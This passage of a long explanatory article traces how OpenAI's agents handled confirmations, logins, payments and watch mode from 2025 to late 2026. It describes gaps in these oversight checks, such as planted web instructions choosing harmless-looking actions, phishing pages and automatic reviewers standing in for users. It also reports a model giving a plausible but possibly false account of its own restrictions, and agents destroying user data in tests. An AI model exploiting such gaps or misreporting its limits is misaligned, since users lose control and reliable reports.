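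As written, ChatGPT's default is looser than Operator's rule. Operator's prompt required confirmation before any edit to data, while ChatGPT now asks about an edit in a connected app only if the edit seems risky enough. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI lists creating, editing or deleting "a file or record" among actions that can need extra review. OpenAI doesn't say which edits are low-risk, so a user can't tell in advance whether ChatGPT will ask before, for example, changing a due date in a project tracker.

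"Allow all actions" is a clearer break with 2025, when OpenAI gave users no way to turn confirmations off. OpenAI labels the option as carrying "elevated risk" and leaves it out of the standard menus for a whole account or workspace, so people can choose it only for a particular app or account. The same was true in a 23 October copy of OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

Users can also loosen the rule during a task. Before ChatGPT acts, it may show a card with the app and the proposed action. Users can allow the action once or decline it, and some can also choose to allow low-risk actions from then on, or to "Always allow" the app's supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of employer-managed workspaces, or for actions that need an additional safety review.

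The strictest setting, "Always ask", goes further than anything in Operator. It makes ChatGPT get permission even to read from an app, while Operator's prompt had no rule about reading. Some actions also moved from confirmation to refusal. OpenAI told administrators in July that it may block some especially risky actions rather than ask the user, though it didn't name them.

Since August 2026, ChatGPT Work has been able to start a task when something happens in a connected app, such as a new email arriving. The shoe errand, by contrast, began with a request from the user. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews it. If the action counts as low-risk, it can go ahead while the user is away.

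### What the cloud browser still has to ask

The cloud browser's settings for visiting websites are "Always ask", "Auto approve" and "Always allow". None of them affects confirmations, because OpenAI treats permission to visit a site as separate from approval of what ChatGPT does there. The agent should therefore still ask before booking a table, even if the user has picked "Always allow".

Operator's system card doesn't describe a separate permission for each website, so this appears to be an additional check. The agent asks for this permission earlier in the task than it asks for a confirmation, when the user can judge the website's address but not yet what the agent will do there.

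The January 2025 confirmation rule was almost unchanged in a copy of the help page from 28 November 2026. OpenAI still promised that ChatGPT would ask before bookings, payments and anything else that could be hard to reverse or create a legal or account commitment. One task it suggested was to find an appointment at the DMV, the office that issues driving licences in many US states, and prepare "a booking for your approval".

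The rule is less clear for another suggested task, reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. Operator would have had to ask before editing that data. Under the newer wording, whether the agent has to ask depends on whether a changed record is "hard to reverse", and accountants and software designers might disagree about that.

OpenAI made the rule stricter for personal information. The desktop version of ChatGPT has a built-in browser, in which some websites offer "site tools", functions that ChatGPT can call instead of clicking through the page. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, in a copy from 5 September 2026, ChatGPT asks before it makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions, sends a message or shares personal information. If the information is sensitive, it also has to explain what it will send, where and why,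 and then ask immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

In January 2025, Operator could fill in a form without asking, because that counted as an intermediate step. The rules in place in September 2026 addressed this weakness by requiring separate approval for handing over sensitive details. ChatGPT can still help with updating a shopping cart, which still isn't on the list of things it must ask about.

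### When software gives the approval

In a few places, OpenAI now lets an automatic check replace the user's answer. The most direct case is "Auto-review", a mode that applies when ChatGPT works on the user's own computer or when the user runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, describes how the mode worked on 3 September 2026.

Normally, ChatGPT can read and edit files and run routine commands inside a set workspace. It has to ask the user before going outside that workspace or using the internet. Auto-review mode keeps the same boundary but sends those requests to an automatic reviewer instead of the user. The user has to enable the mode in the settings and then select it, and OpenAI warns on the same screen that "Auto-review can make mistakes". A third mode, "Full access", removes both the boundary and the need to ask.

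The page covers files, commands and internet access, but doesn't mention purchases or messages. On the same date, OpenAI gave business administrators control over "automatic review" and "saved approvals" as part of a set of policies for browsers and desktop apps, so automatic review may apply to more than files and commands. Neither document shows that it can approve a purchase, and on other pages from the same autumn OpenAI still promises that the user will approve purchases.

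The cloud browser's "Auto approve" setting works similarly, in that ChatGPT decides whether a new website seems safe. In connected apps, "Allow low-risk actions" also depends on an automatic judgement, because the system has to classify an action as low-risk or not before it can determine whether to show the user a card.

Automatic review can also be added to the user's approval. Before each use of a site tool, ChatGPT checks the tool and the data the tool would receive, without replacing any of the user's confirmations. Replacing the user with an automatic check would catch more errors only if the check were better than the user at finding them. An added check doesn't have to meet that standard, because it can only catch more errors unless it gives the user a false sense of security.

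The first reviewers were wary of the most permissive settings. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, based on a trial on a desktop computer, rejects giving it full access to run whatever it likes ("Not a chance") but accepts letting it use any app for the length of a specific job, provided the default permissions stay on.

### Would fewer questions make users safer?

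The argument for asking less often is that people stop reading questions they always answer the same way. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user's request on OpenAI's community forum, illustrates this. The user keeps a list of software tasks in Notion and has ChatGPT update fields such as the status and the sprint. ChatGPT asked for confirmation of every update, and the user always approved. The user complains about lost time, but the repeated requests also affect safety, because someone who has approved a hundred updates in a row will probably approve the next one, even if it changes the wrong page.

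However, each question that OpenAI removes gives users one fewer chance to catch an error, and even bored users catch some.

Both points are true, and the numbers from OpenAI's first test help to show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that Operator asks in 92% of cases and that users, worn down by constant questions, catch half of the errors they are shown. As before, 2.7 of the five serious errors per 100 tasks get through. Now suppose OpenAI drops the questions about low-risk actions, and users pay more attention to those that remain and catch 80%. Only 1.3 serious errors get through. All eight of the easily reversed errors do, up from about 4.3, but the user can fix each of those in a few minutes. (The 50% and the 80% are invented for the illustration.)

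On those assumptions, asking less is the better policy. But they require the software to sort actions correctly, and OpenAI's list of serious errors gives reason for doubt. Two of the five were batches of emails that lost their labels. The software might treat changing a label as low-risk, because it only becomes serious when the agent does it to hundreds of messages and the user can't remember which label each one had. If the software let those two errors through without asking, 2.8 serious errors would get past the user, slightly more than under constant questions. Users would have to catch more than five in six of the remaining errors for the change to be an improvement.

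If ChatGPT asks for permission only before actions that look risky, an attacker who plants instructions in a web page could also exploit this by choosing actions that look harmless.

The case for asking fewer questions depends on whether users become more attentive as a result, and on how well the software recognises a risky action. OpenAI's published tests of confirmations cover neither, because they measure only whether the agent asked. A better test would show real users a wrong order or a misaddressed email and compare how many noticed the mistake among those who had answered two questions that day and those who had answered fifty.

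The models still make this kind of mistake, which makes it harder to do without the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 on OpenAI's test of whether a model avoids accidentally destroying a user's data, slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88. In a harder test, the model had to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.4 left the user's work intact 53% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't carry over to everyday errands, but they are a reason for the agents to keep asking before deletions.

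The case for removing a question is strongest when the action is frequent, narrow and easy to reverse, like the updates in Notion. The forum user proposed approvals that covered one kind of action, a few chosen pages or the next 30 minutes. Such an approval would save nearly all the clicks and limit any damage to the pages or half-hour the user had in mind. "Always allow" is much broader, since it covers an app's supported actions with no end date. OpenAI has moved some way towards time limits for businesses. Since September 2026, their administrators have been able to set how long a website approval lasts.

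## Who had to log in, and what changed?

When Operator or ChatGPT agent reached a login page, the user had to take over the browser and sign in. In most of its later products, OpenAI still requires the user to handle logins but has made this easier. In ChatGPT Work, the user can type the password into a form instead of operating the browser. Since December 2026, some users have only had to approve a saved login. OpenAI says its models don't see the password in either case.

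OpenAI loosened the login rule unevenly. The agent in Atlas could use accounts the user was already signed in to, but the cloud browser, launched almost nine months later, couldn't sign in to any site until 25 August 2026.

### Taking over the browser

Suppose the agent needed the old shoe receipt from the user's webmail. It would open the login page, pause and ask the user to take control. In ChatGPT agent, the user did this by opening a menu and choosing "Take over browser", according to OpenAI's help page for the product. The user then typed the password into the login page in the remote browser, while the system took no screenshots.

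After logging in, the user handed back control, and the agent tried to continue where it had stopped. Sometimes it couldn't, and had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

Operator worked in much the same way. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had also trained Operator to ask the user to take over at CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software.

Pausing the screenshots protected a password only if the user typed it during the takeover. OpenAI advised against typing a password into the chat, where the model would read it like any other message, but at least one user did so and found that the agent accepted it.

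### What the agent could do after the login

When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the browser as the logged-in user's. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. This is called a signed-in session. The agent used the same browser as the user had during the takeover, so the mail service treated the agent's clicks as the user's own.

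In the mailbox, the agent could therefore open any message, including those unrelated to shoes. OpenAI warned that an agent signed in to a website could reach emails, files and account settings, and could share the files or change the settings. Takeover did not prevent this. After the user logged in, protection came from confirmations, watch mode and the monitor.

When the agent resumed work, it also resumed taking screenshots. OpenAI kept them with the conversation until the user deleted it, and then had up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of its staff and contractors could view them for purposes such as investigating abuse. Takeover kept the user's password out of the screenshots, but their emails could still appear.

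Cookies persisted from one task to the next, "just like a regular browser", as OpenAI put it. If the user asked for another receipt a week later, the agent might be able to go straight into the mailbox. How long this lasted depended on the website. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep one open for months. Someone who had the agent order groceries every week from a shop with 90-day sessions would log in about four times a year, instead of 52. (The 90 days is only an example.)

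This saved time but removed a check. During a takeover, the user saw which account the agent was about to enter. On later visits, the agent could enter the same account without a takeover.

Users could end a session, but they had to remember to do it. They could log out of every site with one click in Operator's settings. OpenAI recommended on ChatGPT agent's help page that users log out when a task was done and clear the browser's data after sensitive work.

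### Atlas and the user's existing logins

With Operator and ChatGPT agent, the user logged in to each account separately in a remote browser. In Atlas, the agent worked in the user's own browser, where many people would already have signed in to webmail, a bank and a few shops. Those sites showed no login page, so the agent didn't need to ask the user to take over and log in.

The agent still didn't need to see a password. But the user had signed in to those accounts for their own use and had not decided, site by site, to give the agent access. An attacker could plant an instruction in a shoe review to send the agent to any of them. A remote browser could also accumulate signed-in accounts, but only from sites where the user had logged in for the agent.

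In its launch post for Atlas, OpenAI said users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, without their existing logins, to limit its access to sensitive data and the risk of it acting as them on websites. A logged-out agent could compare prices for running shoes but couldn't search the user's email for their shoe size.

When OpenAI announced the Atlas browser's retirement on 9 July 2026, it told users they could export their cookies and passwords to the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Because cookies hold signed-in sessions, people who exported them may have stayed logged in to some sites.

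### The July 2026 ban on signing in

On the day it announced the end of Atlas, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser had a much stricter login rule. According to a July copy of the help page, the browser worked only on public pages. It didn't accept passwords, use autofill or work with password managers, and if a site required a login, "the task stops".

The user couldn't get around this by signing in for the agent. The browser might save cookies, but OpenAI wrote that they "do not enable authenticated browsing at launch". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI's first agent, Operator, could start work in an account as soon as the user had logged in, so the cloud browser was more restricted on this point.

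On the help page, OpenAI gave no reason for the ban. Several of its descriptions of the ban include the words "at launch", which suggests it meant the ban to be temporary. In the launch post for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI told users, "You decide what it can access", but didn't explain why signed-in websites were off limits.

OpenAI allowed agents in signed-in accounts elsewhere that month, so a general worry about them can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which people could sign in, fill in saved details and manage passwords while ChatGPT waited. For tasks that needed an account the user had already opened in Chrome, OpenAI recommended its Chrome extension, which used the existing cookies and sessions much as Atlas had. On 31 August, OpenAI made the extension available in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi too.

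The built-in browser showed the user and ChatGPT the same page, while the cloud browser could keep working in the background. OpenAI may have been less willing to let an agent use someone's accounts out of their sight. But ChatGPT agent's browser had also been remote, and OpenAI had let people log in there. OpenAI also may not yet have finished a safer way to sign in.

In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complains that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site asked for a login. Another used to give the old agent a test account's username and password so it could check a website under development. ChatGPT Work refused to do this, even after the user signed in by hand in the cloud browser.

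When the user asked why, ChatGPT replied that it could not operate a signed-in page unless the browser had "a dedicated secure-auth capability". The refusal itself is better evidence than this explanation, since the refusal matches the July help page and models can give plausible but false accounts of their own restrictions. The explanation would still fit the idea that OpenAI was waiting for a safer method, and OpenAI did later add one.

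The complaint has some merit, because a stolen password for a test account would do little damage and the user had chosen to share it. OpenAI had already advised users of the old agent to keep passwords out of their messages, but that agent still accepted this user's password, and the new one did not.

### The sign-in form

OpenAI lifted the ban on 25 August 2026 for subscribers to Plus and Pro. The login now works as follows, according to the release notes and a November copy of OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser:

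1. ChatGPT reaches a login page on a supported website and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and where the login details would go, for signs of phishing, meaning an attempt to steal them with a deceptive page.
3. ChatGPT presents a sign-in form. The user can check the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live site.
4. The user enters a username and password, and a security code if the site requires one. The form sends the username and password directly to the remote browser.
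5. ChatGPT continues the task in the signed-in session.

OpenAI says that the model doesn't see the username or password, that ChatGPT doesn't store them, and that OpenAI doesn't use them for training.

The form could make phishing harder to notice. During a takeover, the user saw the website and might notice something wrong, but a form inside ChatGPT may seem more trustworthy than the page behind it. If planted text had led the agent to an imitation of the user's mail service, the form could help the attacker collect the password. The second model checks for phishing before the form appears. OpenAI doesn't say on the help page how many fake pages the model catches, and it still tells users to check the address.

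Users can still take over the cloud browser. ChatGPT asks them to when it gets stuck, and they can also request a link to take control. In the November copy, OpenAI's promise about passwords covers only "credentials entered through the secure form", and OpenAI doesn't repeat its 2025 promise to take no screenshots during a takeover. It may well have kept that protection, but the form is the safer place to type a password.

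OpenAI wrote in the release notes that the change let people "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". Its examples included choosing a utility plan, filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurance portal. OpenAI described how the form protects passwords, but it didn't explain why it had banned sign-in seven weeks earlier or what had since made sign-in acceptable.

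### The help page before and after

The two copies of the cloud browser's help page show how much OpenAI rewrote.

| Subject | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites it can use | Supported public sites | Supported public and signed-in sites |
| At a login page | The task stops | ChatGPT pauses and presents the sign-in form |
| Saved cookies | Don't let ChatGPT use an account | Keep the user signed in until the session expires |
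| Clearing a site's data | Not described for single sites | Signs the user out of that site |
| If ChatGPT gets stuck | It may stop and return the page for the user to review | It asks the user to take over |
| Passwords in the chat | "Do not share" them | "Never paste" them |
| Limits on support | No sign-in "at launch" | Some sign-in steps "may not be supported" |

OpenAI changed its examples to match. In July, one example was tracking a parcel on "a public tracking page", and by November the wording was "a tracking website". OpenAI also added examples of tasks that were impossible in July, such as signing in to a utility account to compare plans.

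The November copy lists no separate restriction on which paid plans can use the sign-in form, so OpenAI may have extended it beyond Plus and Pro. The copy also doesn't mention whether the form works with password managers, though OpenAI said in August that it did.

After the rewrite, OpenAI still advised users to keep passwords out of the chat, in slightly firmer terms. The forum user who wanted to send ChatGPT a test login in a message would still be going against OpenAI's instructions, but the form offered another way to sign in to the test site.

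### Staying signed in

*ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, published by the technology site Notebookcheck the day after the change, argues that the problem is the cookie rather than the password. The cookie is enough to get into an account without the password or the second security code, and it now sits on a computer at OpenAI, where the user can't see it.

That describes the risk fairly, but the risk was new only compared with July, because ChatGPT agent's remote browser had also kept its cookies between tasks. OpenAI's August change restored an arrangement its users had accepted a year earlier and added a phishing check and a way to sign out of one site at a time.

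The form worked unevenly in an early test, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The reviewer couldn't get it to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and at other times the browser prompted the reviewer to take over, but the screen froze or no login panel appeared. On an iPhone, the form worked on a site with a simple username and password. The reviewer also took over on Apple's dashboard for affiliate links to solve a CAPTCHA, which needed several attempts.

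After signing in to both sites on the phone, the reviewer could use them from the Mac without logging in again. The cloud browser keeps the sessions, so they are available on any device where the user is signed in to ChatGPT. Someone who broke into that account could presumably send the agent to every site where it was still signed in. Confirmations would be little help, because the intruder could approve them.

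### Approving a saved login

The latest change came with dots, always-on assistants inside ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that OpenAI said at the launch that dots could sign in to websites with saved passwords without exposing the passwords to the model.

On 2 December, OpenAI announced that signing in had become "much smoother and more reliable". With the user's approval, a dot can fill in a login from the user's personal 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). The dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

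The user no longer has to type anything, which is easier than a takeover and could be safer if a password manager stops someone from sending a saved password to the wrong address. But it is also easier to approve a login without thinking, whereas in the few seconds it takes to type a password, the user might wonder why the agent needs the account. Xcelcor recommends starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

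None of the products described here lets an agent into an account unless the user has signed in or approved a login. By that measure, OpenAI has kept the user's duty but reduced the effort it takes. Atlas and the Chrome extension came closest to dropping it, because their users may have logged in weeks earlier without an agent in mind.

The older, stricter rule still applies to some tasks. According to Xcelcor's account of OpenAI's help pages, users of dots must take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money". With dots, then, the agent can be signed in to the bank, but the user has to make the transfer. The cloud browser's help page didn't settle this question.

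## Who had to pay, and what changed?

Operator could add items to a shopping basket, but the user had to enter the card details and approve the order. With OpenAI's newest payment feature, the user now saves a card once and the agent pays with a substitute card number.

The user still has to approve the order. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced a consumer product that may buy something without the user approving that purchase, although it plans to offer one.

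### A grocery order in three steps

Buying something through an agent takes three steps: choosing the item, entering the card details and approving the order. People can easily confuse the last two because they usually do both within a minute at an online checkout.

Suppose someone asks Operator to restock their groceries on Instacart, a delivery service that worked with OpenAI on the launch. After they log in, Operator searches for milk, eggs and coffee, picks the brands and sizes, and adds the items to the basket. It doesn't ask about each item, because OpenAI instructed it not to in its system prompt.

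When a site requires a card number at checkout, Operator asks the user to take over and type it, as it would at a login page. After the user hands back the browser, Operator should ask for approval before it submits the order.

BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*, from spring 2025, gives a different order, in which the user confirms that Operator has done the task correctly and then enters the payment details. In that account, Operator doesn't complete the purchase. Both versions are plausible, since a user who has taken over a checkout page can also place the order.

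OpenAI kept this arrangement in ChatGPT agent. The tasks it suggested at launch included "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four".

Takeover kept the card number away from the model and also brought the user to the checkout page. Someone typing in a card number can see the basket and the total, and has good reason to check them before spending money. OpenAI didn't describe this check as a purpose of takeover, but shoppers lost it whenever they no longer had to type in the number.

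### If the shop already has the card

Many people who order groceries online have saved a card with the shop, so the checkout page shows the card's last few digits and they don't have to type anything.

OpenAI's launch posts for Operator and ChatGPT agent don't mention saved cards. The Operator post says the agent asks the user to take over "when inputting sensitive information into the browser". Read literally, that rule doesn't apply to a saved card, so the agent could go straight from the basket to the request for approval. If the shop asked for the card's security code again, the user would presumably have to take over.

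Saved cards matter more for repeat orders, because the agent's browser also kept users signed in to sites. Someone placing a weekly order might have to log in, enter a card and approve the order the first time. The next week, with the session still open and the card saved, they would only have to approve it.

That approval depended on the model being trained to ask for it. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent always asked before financial transactions. Takeover protected the card number but did not limit spending, because an agent signed in to an account with a saved card can make purchases without seeing the number.

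### Instant Checkout

OpenAI tried a different approach to the second step in September 2025. Instant Checkout, which it built with the payments company Stripe, let shoppers buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT without visiting a checkout page.

Search Engine Land, a trade publication about search marketing, set out the sequence:

1. The user finds a product in the chat, taps "Buy", and confirms the payment method and shipping details.
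2. The merchant sends back delivery options through ChatGPT, and the user picks one.
3. The merchant works out the tax and the final price, and ChatGPT shows the total.
4. The user confirms the purchase.
5. ChatGPT passes a payment token to the merchant, which charges the customer through its usual payment provider.

After the buyer chose how to pay in the chat's checkout, Stripe issued a payment token, which stands in for the card details.

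Instant Checkout removed the second step for ChatGPT subscribers who paid with the card already on file. Other shoppers still had to supply a card or use another payment service, but they did so in the chat. OpenAI kept the third step, promising that users would "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken".

Operator picked the coffee itself, whereas in Instant Checkout ChatGPT suggested products and the user tapped "Buy" on one, which made it harder to end up with the wrong item. But Instant Checkout was less useful for groceries, because at launch a shopper could buy only one item at a time.

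OpenAI said each token was valid only for a specific amount and a specific merchant, so a seller that received a token for a $90 pair of shoes could not use it to charge $900, and another shop could not use it at all. Operator's launch documents describe no such cap. Instant Checkout required less of the buyer than Operator did, but it also limited the payment in a way that didn't depend on a model's judgement.

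### Why OpenAI scaled it back

Instant Checkout lasted about five months. OpenAI "quietly removed" it for Shopify merchants and other retailers on 4 March 2026, "at least for now", according to *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) by the research firm Forrester.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information, a technology news site, that "instant checkout is moving to apps", as Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reported. Retailers build these apps to run inside ChatGPT. The spokesperson said OpenAI was making the change to give merchants greater control over the purchase, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.

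The more pressing reason may have been that few merchants had joined. At the launch, OpenAI wrote that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". On 3 March, Shopify's president said around a dozen were selling through AI tools, including Google's and Microsoft's assistants as well as ChatGPT. Retail Systems also repeated a claim from The Information's unnamed source that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

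Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) called the results "lackluster". Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, the marketing software company that owns Search Engine Land, blamed infrastructure, because it is hard to keep prices and stock up to date across tens of millions of products, and trust, because shoppers tend to stay with checkouts they know, such as Apple Pay.

None of these accounts mentions unauthorised purchases or other harm to buyers, so the end of Instant Checkout is poor evidence that OpenAI had come to see the payment method as unsafe. Under the new model, shoppers would finish the purchase on the retailer's own website, according to Retail Insight Network. They would therefore again have to enter a card there unless the shop had one saved.

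### The cloud browser learns to pay

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, its cloud browser stopped a task if a site required payment, and ChatGPT returned the page for the user to review. OpenAI advised people to use it only on websites that needed neither a login nor a payment.

The ban on payments seems to have ended on 25 August, when OpenAI also lifted the ban on signing in. The evidence is one sentence in OpenAI's release note on signed-in websites, where the company promises that ChatGPT Work will "always ask for confirmation" before consequential actions, "such as completing a reservation or payment". Two days later, Assodigitale's *ChatGPT Work ora accede ai siti con login tramite un modulo sicuro* (2026), an Italian report based on the revised help page, listed buying flights among the new tasks and payments among the actions that need approval.

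OpenAI did not separately announce that the cloud browser could now make payments. Its release notes from July to October have no entry on the change, and the August note mentions payment only as an example of an action ChatGPT asks the user about first.

That example would be weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI had already promised a confirmation before any "financial" commitment in July, when the browser couldn't pay for anything. The change in the stated limits is stronger evidence. By the copy of 28 November, OpenAI had removed the statement that the browser could not complete payments and warned instead that "a sign-in or transaction step may not be supported". So payments work on some websites but not others, and OpenAI doesn't list which.

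On the November help page, OpenAI also doesn't explain how card details get into the browser. The secure form takes usernames, passwords and security codes, but OpenAI describes no equivalent for cards. It tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation. The cloud browser can't use passwords or cookies saved in the user's own browser.

That leaves two likely ways to pay. The user can take over the cloud browser and type the card number, as in Operator, or the agent can sign in to a shop where the user has already saved a card. The second would explain why both bans ended together, since the browser couldn't reach a saved card until it could sign in.

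ChatGPT also has to ask before it buys anything in the desktop app's built-in browser. OpenAI says instructions from a website or tool can't authorise a sensitive action. If a shop's page includes the words "the customer has already approved this order", ChatGPT should still ask the customer.

### A card number for the agent

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a dedicated way for agents to pay, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet launched first in dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, but OpenAI also designed it for ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Only Pro subscribers in the United States who are 18 or older and have an eligible US card can use it.

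The user saves a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number.

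OpenAI had kept card numbers away from its agents by having users type them in. With Wallet, it gives the agent a substitute number that works in a shop's existing checkout, so the user no longer has to take over to enter a card for the grocery order.

Wallet also changes how OpenAI enforces the approval. Operator relied on the model to ask. With Wallet, the network issues the number only after the user has approved, so a dot that didn't ask would have no number to pay with. But if the dot is signed in to a shop with a saved card, it could in principle use that card instead, and the user would again be relying on the model to stop and ask.

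The face or fingerprint scan also helps against an intruder in someone's ChatGPT account, because passing a scan on the owner's phone should be much harder than approving an ordinary confirmation. OpenAI requires a check every time, while BGR reported that a similar system of substitute numbers, which Mastercard had announced in spring 2025, might ask for a scan if a purchase seemed unfamiliar or suspicious.

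OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes the substitute number in an English entry but doesn't specify whether it works only for the approved amount and merchant, a detail OpenAI gave users about Instant Checkout. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, which Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests could help in a dispute.

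The purchase can still fail after the user approves it. Shops have spent years building defences against automated buyers, and their fraud systems may decline a legitimate order from a bot. OpenAI tells users to look for the merchant's own confirmation, because approving an order doesn't mean it went through. It has asked websites to recognise signed requests from agents and is working with payment and fraud-prevention companies on the problem. According to Engadget, some companies ban purchases by agents, including Delta, United Airlines and Amazon.

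The table compares the three steps across the products. The entries for saved cards in Operator, ChatGPT agent and the cloud browser are inferences from OpenAI's wording.

| Product | Choosing the item | Card details | Approving the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Agent | User types them, unless the shop has a saved card | User |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026 | User, from ChatGPT's suggestions | Card on file, or user supplies one in the chat | User |
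| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Agent | Not supported | User buys the item elsewhere |
| Cloud browser, November 2026 | Agent | Saved card or takeover, on some sites | User, in the chat |
| ChatGPT Wallet in dots, November 2026 | Agent | Substitute number | User, with a security check |

### May any product buy without asking?

No OpenAI consumer product is known to have permission to spend money without the user's approval of the individual purchase. For Wallet, CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) states this directly: the first release doesn't allow purchases "without individual authorization". (Bank transfers and share trading raise separate questions, because OpenAI's early agents refused them altogether.)

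Some reports have given a different impression. When Visa announced a deal with OpenAI on 10 June 2026, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) described ChatGPT as able to "independently shop and complete transactions" at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) was more careful, reporting that agents could "eventually" buy things without a manual checkout each time. It added that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide when an agent needed approval. When Wallet launched five months later, with Visa as a partner, users had to approve every purchase.

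Two gaps remain in the rule. One is the "Allow all actions" setting for connected apps. If an app offered purchases, the setting might let ChatGPT buy without asking, though there is no evidence that any app works this way. The other is recurring bills, which the user approves once and then pays every month. For example, one task OpenAI suggested in August was choosing a utility plan for a new apartment and signing up for it.

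OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* says these controls are "not part of the initial rollout". Neither report gives a date for them.

Someone might then let a dot spend, for example, up to $60 a week on groceries. The limit would cap what a faulty or hijacked agent could spend, and the user wouldn't have to answer questions about routine purchases every week. But it wouldn't stop the dot from buying the wrong groceries. One of the five serious errors in OpenAI's first test of Operator was a wrong item in a food delivery, and an order like that could easily cost less than $60.

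## Did the user have to keep watching, and what became of the other temporary limits?

At first, the user had to keep watching on sensitive websites. Operator paused in webmail if the user went idle or left the page, and ChatGPT agent did the same in email and bank accounts. OpenAI kept a version of the rule in Atlas for sites such as banks. In ChatGPT Work, the cloud browser can keep working in a signed-in account after the user closes their laptop, and OpenAI's help page for the browser doesn't mention any sites the user must watch.

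In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" three limits: watch mode, the switching off of ChatGPT's memory for the agent, and the restrictions on what the agent's terminal could fetch from the internet. OpenAI's later products are less restrictive in all three areas, but the company doesn't appear to have announced any of the changes as the end of a temporary limit.

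| Area | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Atlas | ChatGPT Work in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Required in sensitive contexts, such as email and bank accounts | Required on "specific sensitive sites", such as banks | No rule mentioned |
| Stored personal information | Memory off | Agent could use browser memories if the user turned them on | Files from earlier tasks stay available |
| Code and internet access | Terminal could download only images, certain datasets and related information | Agent could not run code in the browser or download files | Code can reach the internet, apparently any site by default |

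### When watch mode came on

OpenAI introduced watch mode for websites where "the impact of mistakes may be higher". Its example was email, where Operator might accidentally share sensitive information. Operator showed a warning when it paused, and the user could resume the task after returning.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI added bank accounts to the examples and specified that watch mode stayed on "for the rest of the trajectory", or until the task ended. On the shoe errand, if the agent first looked up the size in the user's webmail, the user would also have to watch it browse the shoe shops. If it compared shops first and opened the mailbox last, the user could ignore most of the task.

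OpenAI didn't explain why watch mode lasted so long. One good reason would be that once an agent has read someone's email, it can leak the contents on any site it visits.

The rule covered only the visual browser, so as written it didn't apply if the agent read the same mailbox through a connector. The connector couldn't send or delete anything at the time, but an agent that had read a message could still leak it.

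On other sites, users could already leave the agent alone. According to the product's help page, they could set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. A repeated task that opened a watched site would presumably have stopped there until the user came back. The change in 2026 was therefore to allow unattended work inside people's accounts.

### What could a watching user catch?

The model is supposed to request confirmation just before a consequential action, and it did so about nine times in ten. A user who is watching can also see the steps between confirmations, and might notice the agent opening the wrong message or copying a home address into a form that didn't need one.

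Having the user watch would have added little protection against the five serious errors in OpenAI's first test of Operator. Each error ended in an action that Operator was supposed to ask the user to confirm, such as sending an email or removing labels, so confirmations could in principle have stopped all five.

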